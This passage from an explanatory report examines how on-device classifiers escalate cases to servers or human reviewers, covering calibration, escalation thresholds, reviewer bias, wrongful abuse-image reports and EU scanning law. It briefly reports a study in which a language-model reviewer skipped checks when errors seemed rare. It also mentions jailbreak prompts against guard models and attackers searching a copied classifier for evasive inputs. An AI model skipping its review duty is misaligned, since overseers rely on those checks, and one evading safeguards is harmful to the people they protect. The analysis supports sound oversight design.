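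In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) looked for such differences across the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. In one comparison, distillation raised a student's overall accuracy from 68.64% to 69.85% but significantly changed the relative accuracy of 190 categories. At the 5% significance level they used, about 50 categories would show such a change by chance alone.

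Developers therefore have to calibrate the exact model they put on the device and test it separately on the groups and categories where a mistake would matter.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Once scores are calibrated, costs determine which cases to escalate. The rule is known as Chow's reject option, after the engineer C. K. Chow. Let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, M the cost of missing a fraud, F the cost of wrongly refusing an honest customer and R the cost of a review. Approving the payment on the device has an expected cost of p × M, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. If a review always gives the right answer, the device should escalate whenever R is lower than both, which means whenever

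R / M < p < 1 − R / F.

If a review costs €2, a missed fraud €100 and a wrong refusal €40, the device should escalate payments with a chance of fraud between 2% and 95%. It can approve those below 2% and refuse those above 95%.

The upper limit rises with the harm of a wrongful action. If we put the harm of a mistaken police report at €10,000, the device could act alone only above 99.98%. To show that flags in this range are wrong less than once in 5,000 cases, testers would need about 15,000 of them without an error. Few developers could assemble such a test for a rare offence, and any who did would have to repeat it after every update. This is a practical argument for the cautious principle, which removes the upper limit and has the device escalate everything above the lower one.

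Poor calibration directly costs money. If payments that score 1% are actually fraudulent 5% of the time, the device approves them at an expected cost of €5 each, when a review would have cost €2.

Reviewers and servers also make mistakes, so *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) adjusts the rule to account for them. The device keeps its own answer if its confidence is at least 1 minus the sum of the server's error rate and a penalty for asking the server, expressed on the same scale. If the server is wrong 4% of the time and the penalty is equivalent to another 1% of errors, the threshold is 95%. When the device's scores are imperfect, the average extra loss from using this threshold is no greater than their calibration error.

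### When reviewers can't take every case

The cost rule assumes that a reviewer is available for every case that warrants review. Suppose a payment company handles 100,000 payments a day, with the same costs as before, and the device is not allowed to refuse any payment by itself.

| Chance of fraud | Payments a day | Frauds among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 20% | 400 | 80 |
| 5% | 1,500 | 75 |
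| 3% | 3,000 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 95,000 | 95 |

The 2% threshold sends 5,000 payments to reviewers, including 295 of the 390 frauds. If the reviewers can handle only 2,000 a day, the threshold has to rise to about 4%, and they see 205 frauds. If they can handle only 500, it has to rise to about 10%, and they see 130 frauds.

Cutting capacity from 5,000 reviews to 2,000 saves €6,000 a day but lets through frauds worth €9,000, so the company would gain by hiring more reviewers. Calibrated scores make this calculation possible. With only a ranking, the company could fill the queue but couldn't tell how much it was losing on the cases it didn't review.

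The order of a shared queue should also depend on what is at stake in each case. A 1% chance of losing €1,000 is worse than a 5% chance of losing €20, so reviewers should see the larger payment first even though its score is lower.

### What different escalation rules guarantee

| Rule | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | None by itself, but lowest expected cost if the scores are right | Calibrated scores and known costs |
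| Learned deferral | None beyond its test results | Future cases resemble the training cases |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss stays below a chosen limit | New cases come from the same source as the calibration cases |

A confidence threshold escalates cases that are difficult for the on-device model, even if they are just as difficult for the server model. Learned deferral tries to predict which cases the server model would handle better. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes a simple version. The method calibrates both models, groups validation cases by the small model's confidence, and measures how much more confident the large model is in each group. The small model then handles the groups where the large model's confidence advantage is smallest.

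Conformal risk control sets a threshold from past cases and adds a correction for their limited number. *Black-Box Edge AI Model Selection with Conformal Latency and Accuracy Guarantees* (2025) explains how it bounds the expected loss on new data. To limit missed frauds to 5%, for example, a developer could collect n known frauds and choose the highest threshold at which the number missed, k, satisfies

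(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05.

With 499 known frauds, the threshold may miss up to 24. A limit of 0.1% would require at least 999 known frauds, and with 999 the threshold could not miss any. The scores don't have to be calibrated for this to work, but if they separate fraud from honest payments poorly, the threshold will be very low and the device will escalate many honest payments.

The guarantee is an average, so a system could meet the 5% limit while missing 2% of the frauds against 90% of customers and 32% of those against the other 10%.

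*Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* applies a related method to the choice between device and cloud. The device produces a list of likely labels for each input. A list is adequate if the cloud model would give its labels a high enough total probability. The procedure ranks a batch of inputs by how adequate their lists are likely to be, then sends the lowest-ranked inputs to the cloud until the estimated share of inadequate lists among the rest falls to a chosen limit. The estimate is based on reference inputs that the cloud model has already labelled.

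On CIFAR-100, the device's model was highly overconfident, and ordinary confidence thresholds often failed to keep within the limit, while the conformal rule did. But the guarantee covers only agreement with the cloud model, which may itself be wrong. The procedure processed inputs in batches of 100, so it suits a photo library, where results can wait, better than a shop till, where they can't.

### What recent cascades achieve

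Cascades can keep most of a large model's accuracy at a much lower cost. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested them on marking students' work. It used the cheapest confidence threshold that kept kappa, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when agreement is perfect, within 0.02 of the large model's. With one pair of models, this cut costs by 76% and the median wait by 61%. The study used the same data to choose the threshold and to evaluate it, though a cross-check suggested that this made little difference.

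*JevCascade* (2026) used language models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters, the smallest about the size a phone can run. On seven sets of questions, the cascade matched the largest model's accuracy with 1.0 to 6.3 units of compute, compared with 11 for always using the largest model. On six of the sets, it was more accurate than the largest model. But on at least one set, choosing which cases to escalate by confidence did not beat choosing them at random. *JevCascade* therefore recommends testing the escalation rule for each model and dataset.

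### Errors that no threshold escalates

In the three-bin example above, the model makes 220 errors in 1,000 predictions. Escalating everything with a confidence below 0.9 sends half the predictions to the server, including 170 of the errors. The other 50 errors are in the bin with an average confidence of 0.98, so they stay on the device. If developers recalibrate the model so that the 500 predictions in this bin score 0.90, the score will match their accuracy but won't separate the 50 errors from the 450 correct predictions. A threshold of 0.95 will then escalate all 500.

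A system that escalates on suspicion has the same weakness at the low end of the scale, because it never forwards a fraudulent payment that scores close to zero. Someone who has copied the model can search for such inputs, as Guyomard and colleagues did with SafetyCore.

Calibration can also fail when inputs change. Temperature scaling and conformal methods both assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set them up. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine language models that judge whether a chatbot's input or output is safe. Most were overconfident, and even the best had an average ECE above 10%. On prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety rules, the model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. It classified most of these prompts correctly, but its scores would have been a poor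 guide to which ones to escalate.

Compression can add to the problem. Bouguerra and colleagues found that quantized models performed less well when the kind of image changed, even though their calibration on ordinary images often improved. They also relied more on misleading cues, such as an animal's usual background. *Recti-Q* (2026) describes a 4-bit model that labeled a stop sign "no entrance" when the full model labeled it correctly. A small added component recovered much of the lost accuracy, but its developers had to know about the weakness first.

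### Auditing what the device clears

Random audits can find confident errors because they select cases regardless of score. The device sends a small random sample of the cases it has cleared to a reviewer, and the number of errors in the sample is used to estimate the number among all cleared cases. In the payment example, the device approves 95,000 low-risk payments a day, including 95 frauds. Each day, a 1% audit would take 950 reviews and find about one fraud. After a month, the company could estimate the number of missed frauds to within about 40%.

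Audits are better at detecting sudden changes. If a new scam raised the number of missed frauds to 950 a day, the same audit would find about 10 on the first day instead of one, even though the device's scores might not change.

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence when true cases are rare. If reviewers examine 3,000 cleared items and all are harmless, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. An audit of that size would almost certainly miss material that makes up one image in a million. A company can make better use of its reviewers by auditing, say, 10% of the cases just below the threshold and 0.1% of the other cleared cases. Each error found in the 0.1% sample then represents about 1,000 errors among those other cases. But every cleared case needs some chance of selection, or the audit will miss the same kinds of errors the threshold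 does.

For payments, this does little harm to privacy, because the bank normally receives the details anyway and customers often report frauds that it missed. But a 1% audit of a private library of 10,000 photos would show a stranger 100 pictures that the device had found nothing wrong with. Nearly all photos audited this way would come from innocent people. On an end-to-end encrypted service, the audit would also defeat the purpose of the encryption.

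Some alternatives reveal less. Developers could plant test images on their own phones or ask volunteers for photos, though offenders would be unlikely to take part. A phone could also run a larger model on some of its photos overnight, while charging, and report only how often the two models disagreed. This would expose errors caused by compression, but not errors that both models make. If a service rules out all audits of private messages, nobody can measure how much its classifier misses there.

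## Whether review catches the device's mistakes

The principle that a device should never decide alone is based on the assumption that the second decision is better than the first and is wrong in different cases. A reviewer who agrees with every flag adds delay and exposes private pictures without protecting anyone.

### What a second decision is worth

In the earlier example, a service carries a billion images a day, 1,000 of them illegal, and its classifier correctly flags 900 of the illegal images. If reviewers confirm 95% of those flags, or 855, the value of their work depends on how many false flags they also confirm.

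| False flags a day | Share wrongly confirmed | Harmless pictures confirmed | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 63% |

A reviewer's confirmation multiplies the odds that a flag is correct. The multiplier is the share of correct flags that reviewers confirm divided by the share of false flags they confirm, which is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 for the careful reviewers and 1.9 for the careless ones. Replacing careless reviewers with careful ones therefore improves precision as much as a tenfold cut in the classifier's false flags would.

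As with escalated web pages, the 5% error rate has to hold for flagged cases, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of 10,000 false flags, 500 remain. A second reviewer with the same error rate would reduce those to 25 if the two make mistakes independently. But if both misjudge the same 500 bath-time photos, the second review removes none of them.

### Reviewers who see mostly true or mostly false flags

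People's error rates change with the mix of cases in front of them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. In most rounds, 10% of the cells were cancerous for one group and 90% for the other. The students knew the proportions but received no feedback after practice.

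The group shown few cancerous cells missed 51.1% of them. The group shown mostly cancerous cells wrongly labelled more than half of the healthy ones as cancerous. Choosing the more common answer when in doubt is partly sensible, since it makes a person right more often. But a reviewer of accusations has a different task, because missing a rare false flag can ruin somebody's life.

Adding reviewers raised both of these error rates. If each reviewer is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. With p at 48.9%, the majority is right 48.4% of the time.

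In the example with 10,000 false flags, about 8% of the pictures in the reviewers' queue are illegal, close to the proportion at which students missed half of the true cases. Suppose a server model first removes 99% of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones. The queue shrinks from 10,900 pictures to 955, of which about 90% are illegal. At that proportion, students wrongly confirmed more than half of the harmless cases. A better filter can make reviewers less careful, although they would still confirm far fewer harmless pictures in total.

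Google's hash matching sends reviewers an even smaller share of false flags. They rejected only 10 of 1,834 flagged items in the EU in 2024. If they had wrongly confirmed half of the false flags, there would have been 20 in total, and the matching would still have been about 98.9% precise. Even weak reviewers therefore leave few mistakes among known images, but weak review would matter far more for new images.

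Epping and colleagues also tested remedies with 290 users of a medical labelling app. One picture in five showed a cancerous cell, and users got feedback on a third of the pictures by seeing the correct answer after they responded. When the feedback pictures had the same mix as the rest, users missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the feedback pictures showed cancerous cells, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

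The best results without changing the feedback came from asking users for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, averaging nine answers per picture, and correcting the averages against known cases. This brought misses down to about 9% and false alarms to about 3%. A company whose reviewers see mostly true flags could try the reverse of the feedback remedy by mixing in many pictures known to be harmless, but the experiment did not test this.

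### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers usually know that a machine has already flagged the case. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

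The size of the effect varies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants made their own identification before an AI system contradicted it. In the easier rounds, where they could see the right answer, they switched to the system's wrong answer in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Committing to an answer first may have kept these figures low. Moderation software could copy this by hiding the classifier's label until the reviewer has chosen one.

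The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they thought well of AI. A review screen that requires one click to confirm a flag but a written explanation to reject it would therefore probably lead to more wrongful confirmations.

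Some of the evidence may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, or gave experts tasks unlike their usual work. Experts doing realistic work showed much weaker bias or none.

But experts can still miss many mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Finding a mistake in a fluent message is a different task from judging a photo, and none of these experiments tested professional moderators on abuse images. The 5% and 50% in the table are therefore assumptions, and a company has to measure its own reviewers' performance.

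### What the picture leaves out

A careful reviewer can still be wrong if the deciding fact isn't in the picture. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes how Mark, a father in San Francisco, used his Android phone to photograph a swelling on his son's genitals. Google disabled his account in February 2021, and a police investigation lasted nearly ten months, according to The Independent. He lost his phone plan and more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, including those of his son's first years. A father in Houston had a similar experience. Gizmodo reports that paediatricians had requested the pictures in both cases.

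The police cleared both men. EFF, an American digital-rights group, blames Google's human review as well as its algorithm. Such a photo doesn't show that a doctor asked for it, so a reviewer who sees only the photo knows no more about this than the classifier does. In Mark's case, Google's staff further intruded on his privacy by looking through his whole collection of family and friend photos, and the company still kept his account closed.

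In other cases the match is correct but the user is wrongly suspected. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Google locked Mark Russo, an app developer, out of his accounts after he uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to his online storage, not knowing that it contained real abuse images. He reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he couldn't get into his accounts for months.

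The hijacked accounts that led ZAC NRW to drop about 2,300 cases followed the same pattern on a larger scale. A moderator who looked only at the images would have confirmed every case. Prosecutors caught the mistake because they also asked who had posted the images.

That kind of review takes time. Wilde reports that a prosecutor had to read each of these referrals before dropping it. The unit's 13 prosecutors completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, which is more than 1,100 each, or about five a day over 220 working days. A social media company could reduce this work by checking for an unfamiliar device or a recent password change before it reports the account's owner.

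### Tips that nobody at the company has read

American investigators have complained about the same problem. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) reports testimony by Fallon McNulty, head of NCMEC's exploited-children division. She said that Meta's reports on hacked accounts identified only the original owners, which led police to dead ends, and that the company repeatedly reported the same viral images. About two-thirds of the country's specialist police units had declined to accept Meta's tips at the time. She also said the reports had improved over the last two years.

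In August 2026 the judge in that case ruled largely for the state. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites the commander of the state's unit, who testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". About 75% required a warrant before police could view the contents, because nobody at Meta had viewed them. He said this share was higher than any other platform's.

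Meta replied that federal law causes it to send some potentially useless tips (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). American law fines providers that knowingly and wilfully fail to report apparent abuse, which gives companies a reason to report when in doubt. The court still ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new abuse material involving New Mexico users before sending it to NCMEC.

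The Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement applies to searches by the government but not by companies. If a company's employee has already opened a file, the police may generally look at what the employee saw. In *United States v. Wilson*, Judge Berzon (2021) considered whether a hash match is enough to let the police open a file without a warrant. Google had matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to images that its employees had classified earlier, but nobody at Google or NCMEC opened his files. A police officer in San Diego opened them without a warrant, then used detailed descriptions of them to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

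The federal appeals court held that this first look was unlawful. The officer learned much more than he could have from the match alone, and he intruded on Wilson's privacy further than anyone at Google had. The government also failed to show that the earlier images were exact duplicates of Wilson's. Even if they were, an employee's look at someone else's copy did not reduce Wilson's rights in his own.

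The court vacated Wilson's conviction, although the match had been correct and the police had found thousands of abuse images on a storage device. Skipping review can therefore weaken a sound prosecution as well as harm an innocent person. A California state court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same four images, so whether police need a warrant depends on which court hears the case.

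Human review at the company has a drawback that the New Mexico order does not mention. If an employee opens the file first, the police may no longer need a warrant, which would have required a second decision by a judge with no stake in the company's review queue. Skipping the warrant is faster, since obtaining one can take days or weeks, according to The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material*.

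### Review in name only

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies without the person having to invoke it. The GDPR makes exceptions for contracts, consent and authorisation by law. Under the first two, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

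An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU blocked a version of this. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's chances of repaying a loan and passed the scores to banks, which took the final decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

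The argument for treating the score as an automated decision had two parts. First, a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, according to the judgment quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Second, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, applicants would otherwise lose the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision.

By analogy, a phone's flag could count as the decision if reviewers almost always follow it. The judgment concerned credit, so courts would still have to decide whether it applies to a flag on a photo. The test is also hard to apply in practice, since reviewers may agree with nearly every flag because nearly every flag is right.

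Suppose 990 of 1,000 flags are correct and reviewers confirm all of those. Careful reviewers who wrongly confirm 5% of the 10 false flags would confirm 99.05% of all flags. Careless reviewers who wrongly confirm half would confirm 99.5%, and those who confirm every flag without looking would confirm 100%. These rates are too close to distinguish good review from none. If the company secretly adds 100 flags that it knows are false, the three groups will confirm about 5, 50 and 100 of them.

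Planted cases show whether reviewers look, but not whether they have the time and authority to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight first as a matter of how an organisation works, and then of screen design. It distinguishes three roles for a person: approving each decision, monitoring the system and stepping in on exceptions, or setting objectives and checking overall performance. Only the first guarantees that somebody examines a case before the account closes or the report goes out.

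### A server or a person

| | Server model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Likely if both models learned from similar data | Fewer in principle, but the flag can sway the reviewer |
| Delay | Often under two seconds | Minutes to days |
| Exposure | The operator receives a readable copy | A stranger sees the picture |
| Harm to the reviewer | None known | Distress and burnout |

A server model applies the same standard at any hour, but it can skip checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewed drafts by another AI system and could look up the original figures one line at a time. The researchers told it how often the drafts were wrong. In almost every review, the model checked either nothing or everything, and it switched to checking everything near the error rate at which checking became worthwhile. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked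 up a line that exposed one. A server model that learns that the device is rarely wrong might similarly stop checking, even though it could catch the mistakes.

People and models also overlook different things. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI judges of clinical notes were worse at noticing missing information than false statements. Physicians in a study it cites missed both about equally. This is a reason to use both human and model review, although the physicians and the AI judges did different tasks.

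Having a server check flagged pictures first also means that reviewers see fewer harmless private pictures. In the earlier example, they would see about 100 a day instead of 10,000. However, the server would wrongly clear 45 illegal images, and the operator's machines would hold a readable copy of every flagged picture.

Someone still has to look at the remaining pictures. The New Mexico commander described burnout among investigators, whose work often requires viewing abuse material. Requiring Meta to review its reports first would spare the police many useless tips, but it would shift part of that burden to Meta's reviewers. These reviewers also need enough time to look properly. The New Mexico court gave Meta 48 hours to have a person review each report of child exploitation that a user submits.

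### What an appeal adds

An appeal can introduce facts that the picture doesn't show. A parent can supply a doctor's letter, and the owner of a hijacked account can show that someone else was logged in. This makes an appeal more independent of the first decision than a second look at the same file.

An appeal works only if the person who hears it is willing to change the outcome. Mark gave Google a document showing that the San Francisco police had found no crime, but the company refused his appeal. According to EFF, Google kept his account closed even after The New York Times contacted it about the case.

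Appeals also correct only some of the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm 50 flags a day, half of the owners appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. The company then corrects 20 mistakes and leaves 30. Someone who has lost access to email and phone may struggle to appeal. The company also can't learn from appeals which offenders the classifier missed, because an offender it cleared has no reason to complain.

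How much an appeal can repair depends on when it happens. A bank can ask a customer to confirm a suspicious payment before refusing it, so the appeal is part of the decision. The New Mexico court ordered a timely appeal for users who say Meta has misjudged their age, a question that a document can usually settle. A company can't warn a suspected abuser before reporting him because he might destroy the evidence, so he can appeal only after the company has reported him.

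## Whether EU law should require human review before a report

Because an appeal comes only after a report, EU lawmakers have tried to have a person review at least some findings before they are reported. A 2021 regulation specified when companies that scan private messages needed someone to confirm a finding before reporting it. Negotiators are now working on a permanent replacement, and the May 2026 draft articles on scanning omit that requirement.

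### The rule of 2021

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. In December 2020 another directive extended it to messaging apps and webmail, so companies could no longer lawfully scan messages for abuse material on their own initiative. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, describes the response in a June 2026 note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The Council and the European Parliament adopted Regulation 2021/1232, usually called the interim regulation, which exempted voluntary scanning from two articles of the ePrivacy Directive if the company met a list of conditions.

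Article 3(1)(g) sets the conditions on human involvement. The European Parliament's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2026) gives the text, merged with changes Parliament wanted to make in March 2026. Point (ii) requires human oversight of the scanning and, where necessary, human intervention. Point (iii) is stricter and bars a company from reporting new material, or the solicitation of children (grooming), to the police or a child-protection organisation "without prior human confirmation".

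Oversight and confirmation are different duties. A company could oversee its scanner by checking a sample of flags every week, but confirming a case requires someone to look at it before the company sends the report.

Point (iii) doesn't apply to matches with known material. The articles don't explain why, but it is probably because a person has already judged the catalogued picture, so the software only has to check whether two pictures are the same. With a new picture, the software has to classify the content itself. Companies' figures for 2024 support the distinction, since a far smaller share of flags was wrong at Google, which matched known images, than at Yubo, which looked for new images and grooming. The exception is harder to defend when the catalogue contains a mistake or somebody has hijacked the account, because matching doesn't detect either problem.

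The rule also covers only reports. Article 3(1)(h) lets a company keep the data to block the user's account, and point (iii) doesn't require it to confirm the finding first. The user can complain afterwards. Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, might still forbid blocking an account this way, but the interim regulation doesn't.

### The Commission's proposal and Parliament's answer

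In May 2022 the European Commission proposed permanent rules, the CSA Regulation, under which authorities could issue a detection order compelling a service to scan. Rudl (2026) notes in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the proposal covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which meant scanning them on users' devices.

Article 10 of the proposal required technology reliable enough to keep errors as low as possible. Providers had to ensure regular human oversight, and human intervention where necessary, particularly after a potential error or case of potential grooming. The article didn't require a person to confirm every new image before the provider reported it.

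Instead, the Commission proposed that companies send their reports to a new agency, the EU Centre, which would check them before passing them to Europol and national police. Negotiators have kept this idea. According to the Council's June note, they have provisionally agreed that the Centre should neither forward nor keep "manifestly unfounded" reports.

Such a filter would stop a picture of a flower, but it might not stop one of an 18-year-old who looks younger, because that mistake is hardly manifest. By the time the Centre rejects a report, the company has already sent out a private picture.

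Under Parliament's position of November 2023, the human decision would come before the search, because a judicial authority would have to approve each order. An order could cover only individual users or a specific group, and only if there were reasonable grounds to link them, even indirectly, to abuse material. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* adds that Parliament wanted orders to be time-limited and used only as a last resort.

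A judge who approves a search can't know whether a later flag will be right, but limiting the search to suspects makes the flags far more reliable. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If one image in a million is illegal, as in the earlier example of a large service, fewer than one flag in 1,000 is right. If 1% of the suspects' images are illegal, about 90% of the flags are right. Parliament's model would therefore greatly reduce the number of false reports, but someone would still have to review the flags to find the roughly 10% that are wrong.

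### Two hits and hidden names

Several governments rewrote the proposal while holding the Council's rotating six-month presidency. In June 2024 Belgium suggested a "two hits" condition for new material. A provider would report a user only after a second flag, which is a match threshold of two.

Whether two hits would have protected people depends on the classifier's error rate. Suppose an innocent user sends 1,000 pictures and errors are independent.

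| False positive rate | Chance of at least one false flag | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 1% | 0.005% |
| One in 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

Requiring a second hit makes a false report about 200 times less likely at the lower error rate. At the higher rate, more than a third of the risk remains, and most of the people spared would be flagged again as they sent more pictures. The rule would also have delayed or prevented the report on an abuser who sent a single new image.

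Denmark dropped the condition in July 2025. The Council of the EU's *LEWP-P meeting on 11 July 2025* (2025), a paper by the Danish Presidency, cites "technical uncertainty" without saying what was uncertain. It also argues that orders for new material already had strict safeguards. An authority could issue one only to a provider that already had an order for known material. Orders would cover pictures, videos and web addresses, but not text or audio, so they would not extend to grooming.

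Another safeguard was pseudonymised detection, which would require the provider to search for new material without letting anyone link a finding to a particular user before a person had verified it. The provider might replace the account name with a code and show a reviewer only the picture. If the reviewer rejected the flag, nobody would look up the name.

Hiding the account from the reviewer limits the damage from a false flag better than ordinary review does, but a stranger still sees the picture, and a face or a school uniform may identify the person in it. It can also remove evidence that would expose other mistakes. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that the account's password changed the day before has no reason to suspect that it was hijacked. The provider could share such facts without the user's name, although each extra detail makes the user easier to identify.

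For encrypted services, the Danish text allowed scanning only on the device, before a message was sent, and only with the user's consent. Several governments opposed compulsory scanning, and Denmark dropped it that autumn. Pingen (2025) reports in *CSAM Regulation* that the Council's mandate of November 26, 2025 contained no detection orders and would have made the interim regulation permanent. Making it permanent would presumably have preserved the duty to confirm new material.

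In a statement on the mandate published by the Council of the EU, Italy objected to mass scanning for unknown material or grooming and warned that it might withdraw its support. The Netherlands welcomed the end of compulsory detection.

### The compromise of May 2026

Cyprus, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2026, tried to combine the two institutions' approaches. The Council's note of May 26, 2026 contains draft articles for both voluntary and compulsory searches of private content.

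Article Z would let companies search unencrypted private messages on their own initiative, and a related article would let them search files stored online. Companies would have to use the EU Centre's data for recognising abuse material and notify the Centre beforehand, with a suggested notice period of five days. National authorities could suspend searches that broke the rules.

Article Y would allow orders to search the private content of specific users. An order would require clear indications, from lawfully acquired information, that these users had used the service for child sexual abuse in the previous 12 months, but they would not need to be suspects in the criminal-law sense. A judge or possibly an independent administrative authority would issue the order, which could last up to 24 months, or 12 for grooming. The draft leaves open whether each kind of search should cover known material,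 new material, grooming or all three.

Article 10 sets the safeguards for both kinds of search. The Presidency wrote that it meant to mirror the interim regulation's technical safeguards "as much as possible", and Article 10 includes most of them.

| Safeguard | Interim regulation | May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible errors | Article 3(1)(e) | Article 10(5)(d) |
| Human oversight | Article 3(1)(g)(ii) | Article 10(6)(d) |
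| Human confirmation before a report of new material or grooming | Article 3(1)(g)(iii) | None in Article 10 |
| Complaints procedure | Article 3(1)(g)(iv) | Article 10(6)(e) |
| Published error figures | Article 3(1)(g)(vii) | Article 83(1) |
| Independent audit of the technology | None | Article 10(4), undecided |

Article 10(6)(d) requires regular human oversight "as necessary" to keep the technology reliable, and human intervention where necessary, in particular when the provider identifies potential errors. This is a poor substitute for having a person confirm each flag before reporting it, because a mistaken flag usually looks like any other until somebody opens the file. A company that checked a small weekly sample could arguably comply while reporting all its other flags without review.

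The Presidency gave no reason for the omission. A confirmation rule could still be in Article 12, which governs the reports, but the May note doesn't reproduce that article. The June note says negotiators have provisionally agreed on Article 12. It mentions a fast procedure for emergencies but not human confirmation.

Article 10 also requires the provider to correct the consequences of a mistake without delay and to handle complaints about closed accounts. The provider must inform the user of a finding, but only once the police confirm that this won't disturb an investigation. According to the same June note, the agreed period of non-disclosure is six months, so a wrongly reported person might go that long without knowing about the mistake.

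Article 83(1) would require companies to publish the "numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" of each technology. The interim regulation used the same words, and companies responded with figures that nobody could compare. The draft doesn't define the ratio either. Requiring companies to publish both the number of items scanned and the number of flags that reviewers rejected would solve most of this problem. But a company can count rejected flags only if people review them, so weak review would also make the published error figures unreliable.

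### What the encryption clause means for devices

Negotiators have provisionally agreed on a paragraph 4a in Article 1, which states that the regulation shall not weaken or circumvent encryption, or oblige a provider to decrypt messages or create access to them. The Council's May note says this takes encrypted content out of the regulation altogether, so companies could neither search it voluntarily nor be ordered to. The Council's June note instead says that encrypted communications are within the regulation's scope, but that the regulation must not undermine their protection.

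This difference could be decisive for a classifier on a phone. The phone examines a message before encrypting it, so nobody has to decrypt anything. If encrypted services are out of scope, a company that scans their messages on the device gets no exemption from the confidentiality rules. If they are in scope, the company could argue that a voluntary scan isn't an obligation and leaves the encryption intact. Opponents would reply that reading a message just before encryption does "circumvent" it.

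The clause may be changed or removed. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports on a leaked proposal by Ireland, which now holds the presidency, to remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning.

Photos are a simpler case if the storage company holds the keys, as Apple did for iCloud in 2021. A scan like the one Apple planned would probably count as a voluntary search of stored files. Apple's design set a threshold of 30 matches and had a reviewer check the matches before every report, which would have protected users from mistaken reports more than Article 10 requires.

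### The position in December 2026

In March 2026, Parliament agreed to extend the interim regulation only under much narrower conditions, though it kept the rule on human confirmation. A judicial authority would have to identify the users concerned, and companies could look for new material or grooming only after someone had reported a specific case. A Council spokesperson said most governments thought these changes would make the measure ineffective, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*. On March 26 Parliament voted down the extension by 311 to 228, and the regulation lapsed on April 3.

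The governments then revived the rules as a new regulation, 2026/1881. In July, 314 members of Parliament voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejection, but rejection needed an absolute majority of 361, according to Patrick Breyer's figures, quoted by Tsai. The regulation is valid until April 3, 2028, and ntv's *Meta & Co. dürfen in der EU bald wieder private Chats durchsuchen* (2026) reports that it covers only unencrypted messages. The Presidency had suggested copying the expired text as closely as possible, so the duty to confirm new material and grooming is probably in force again.

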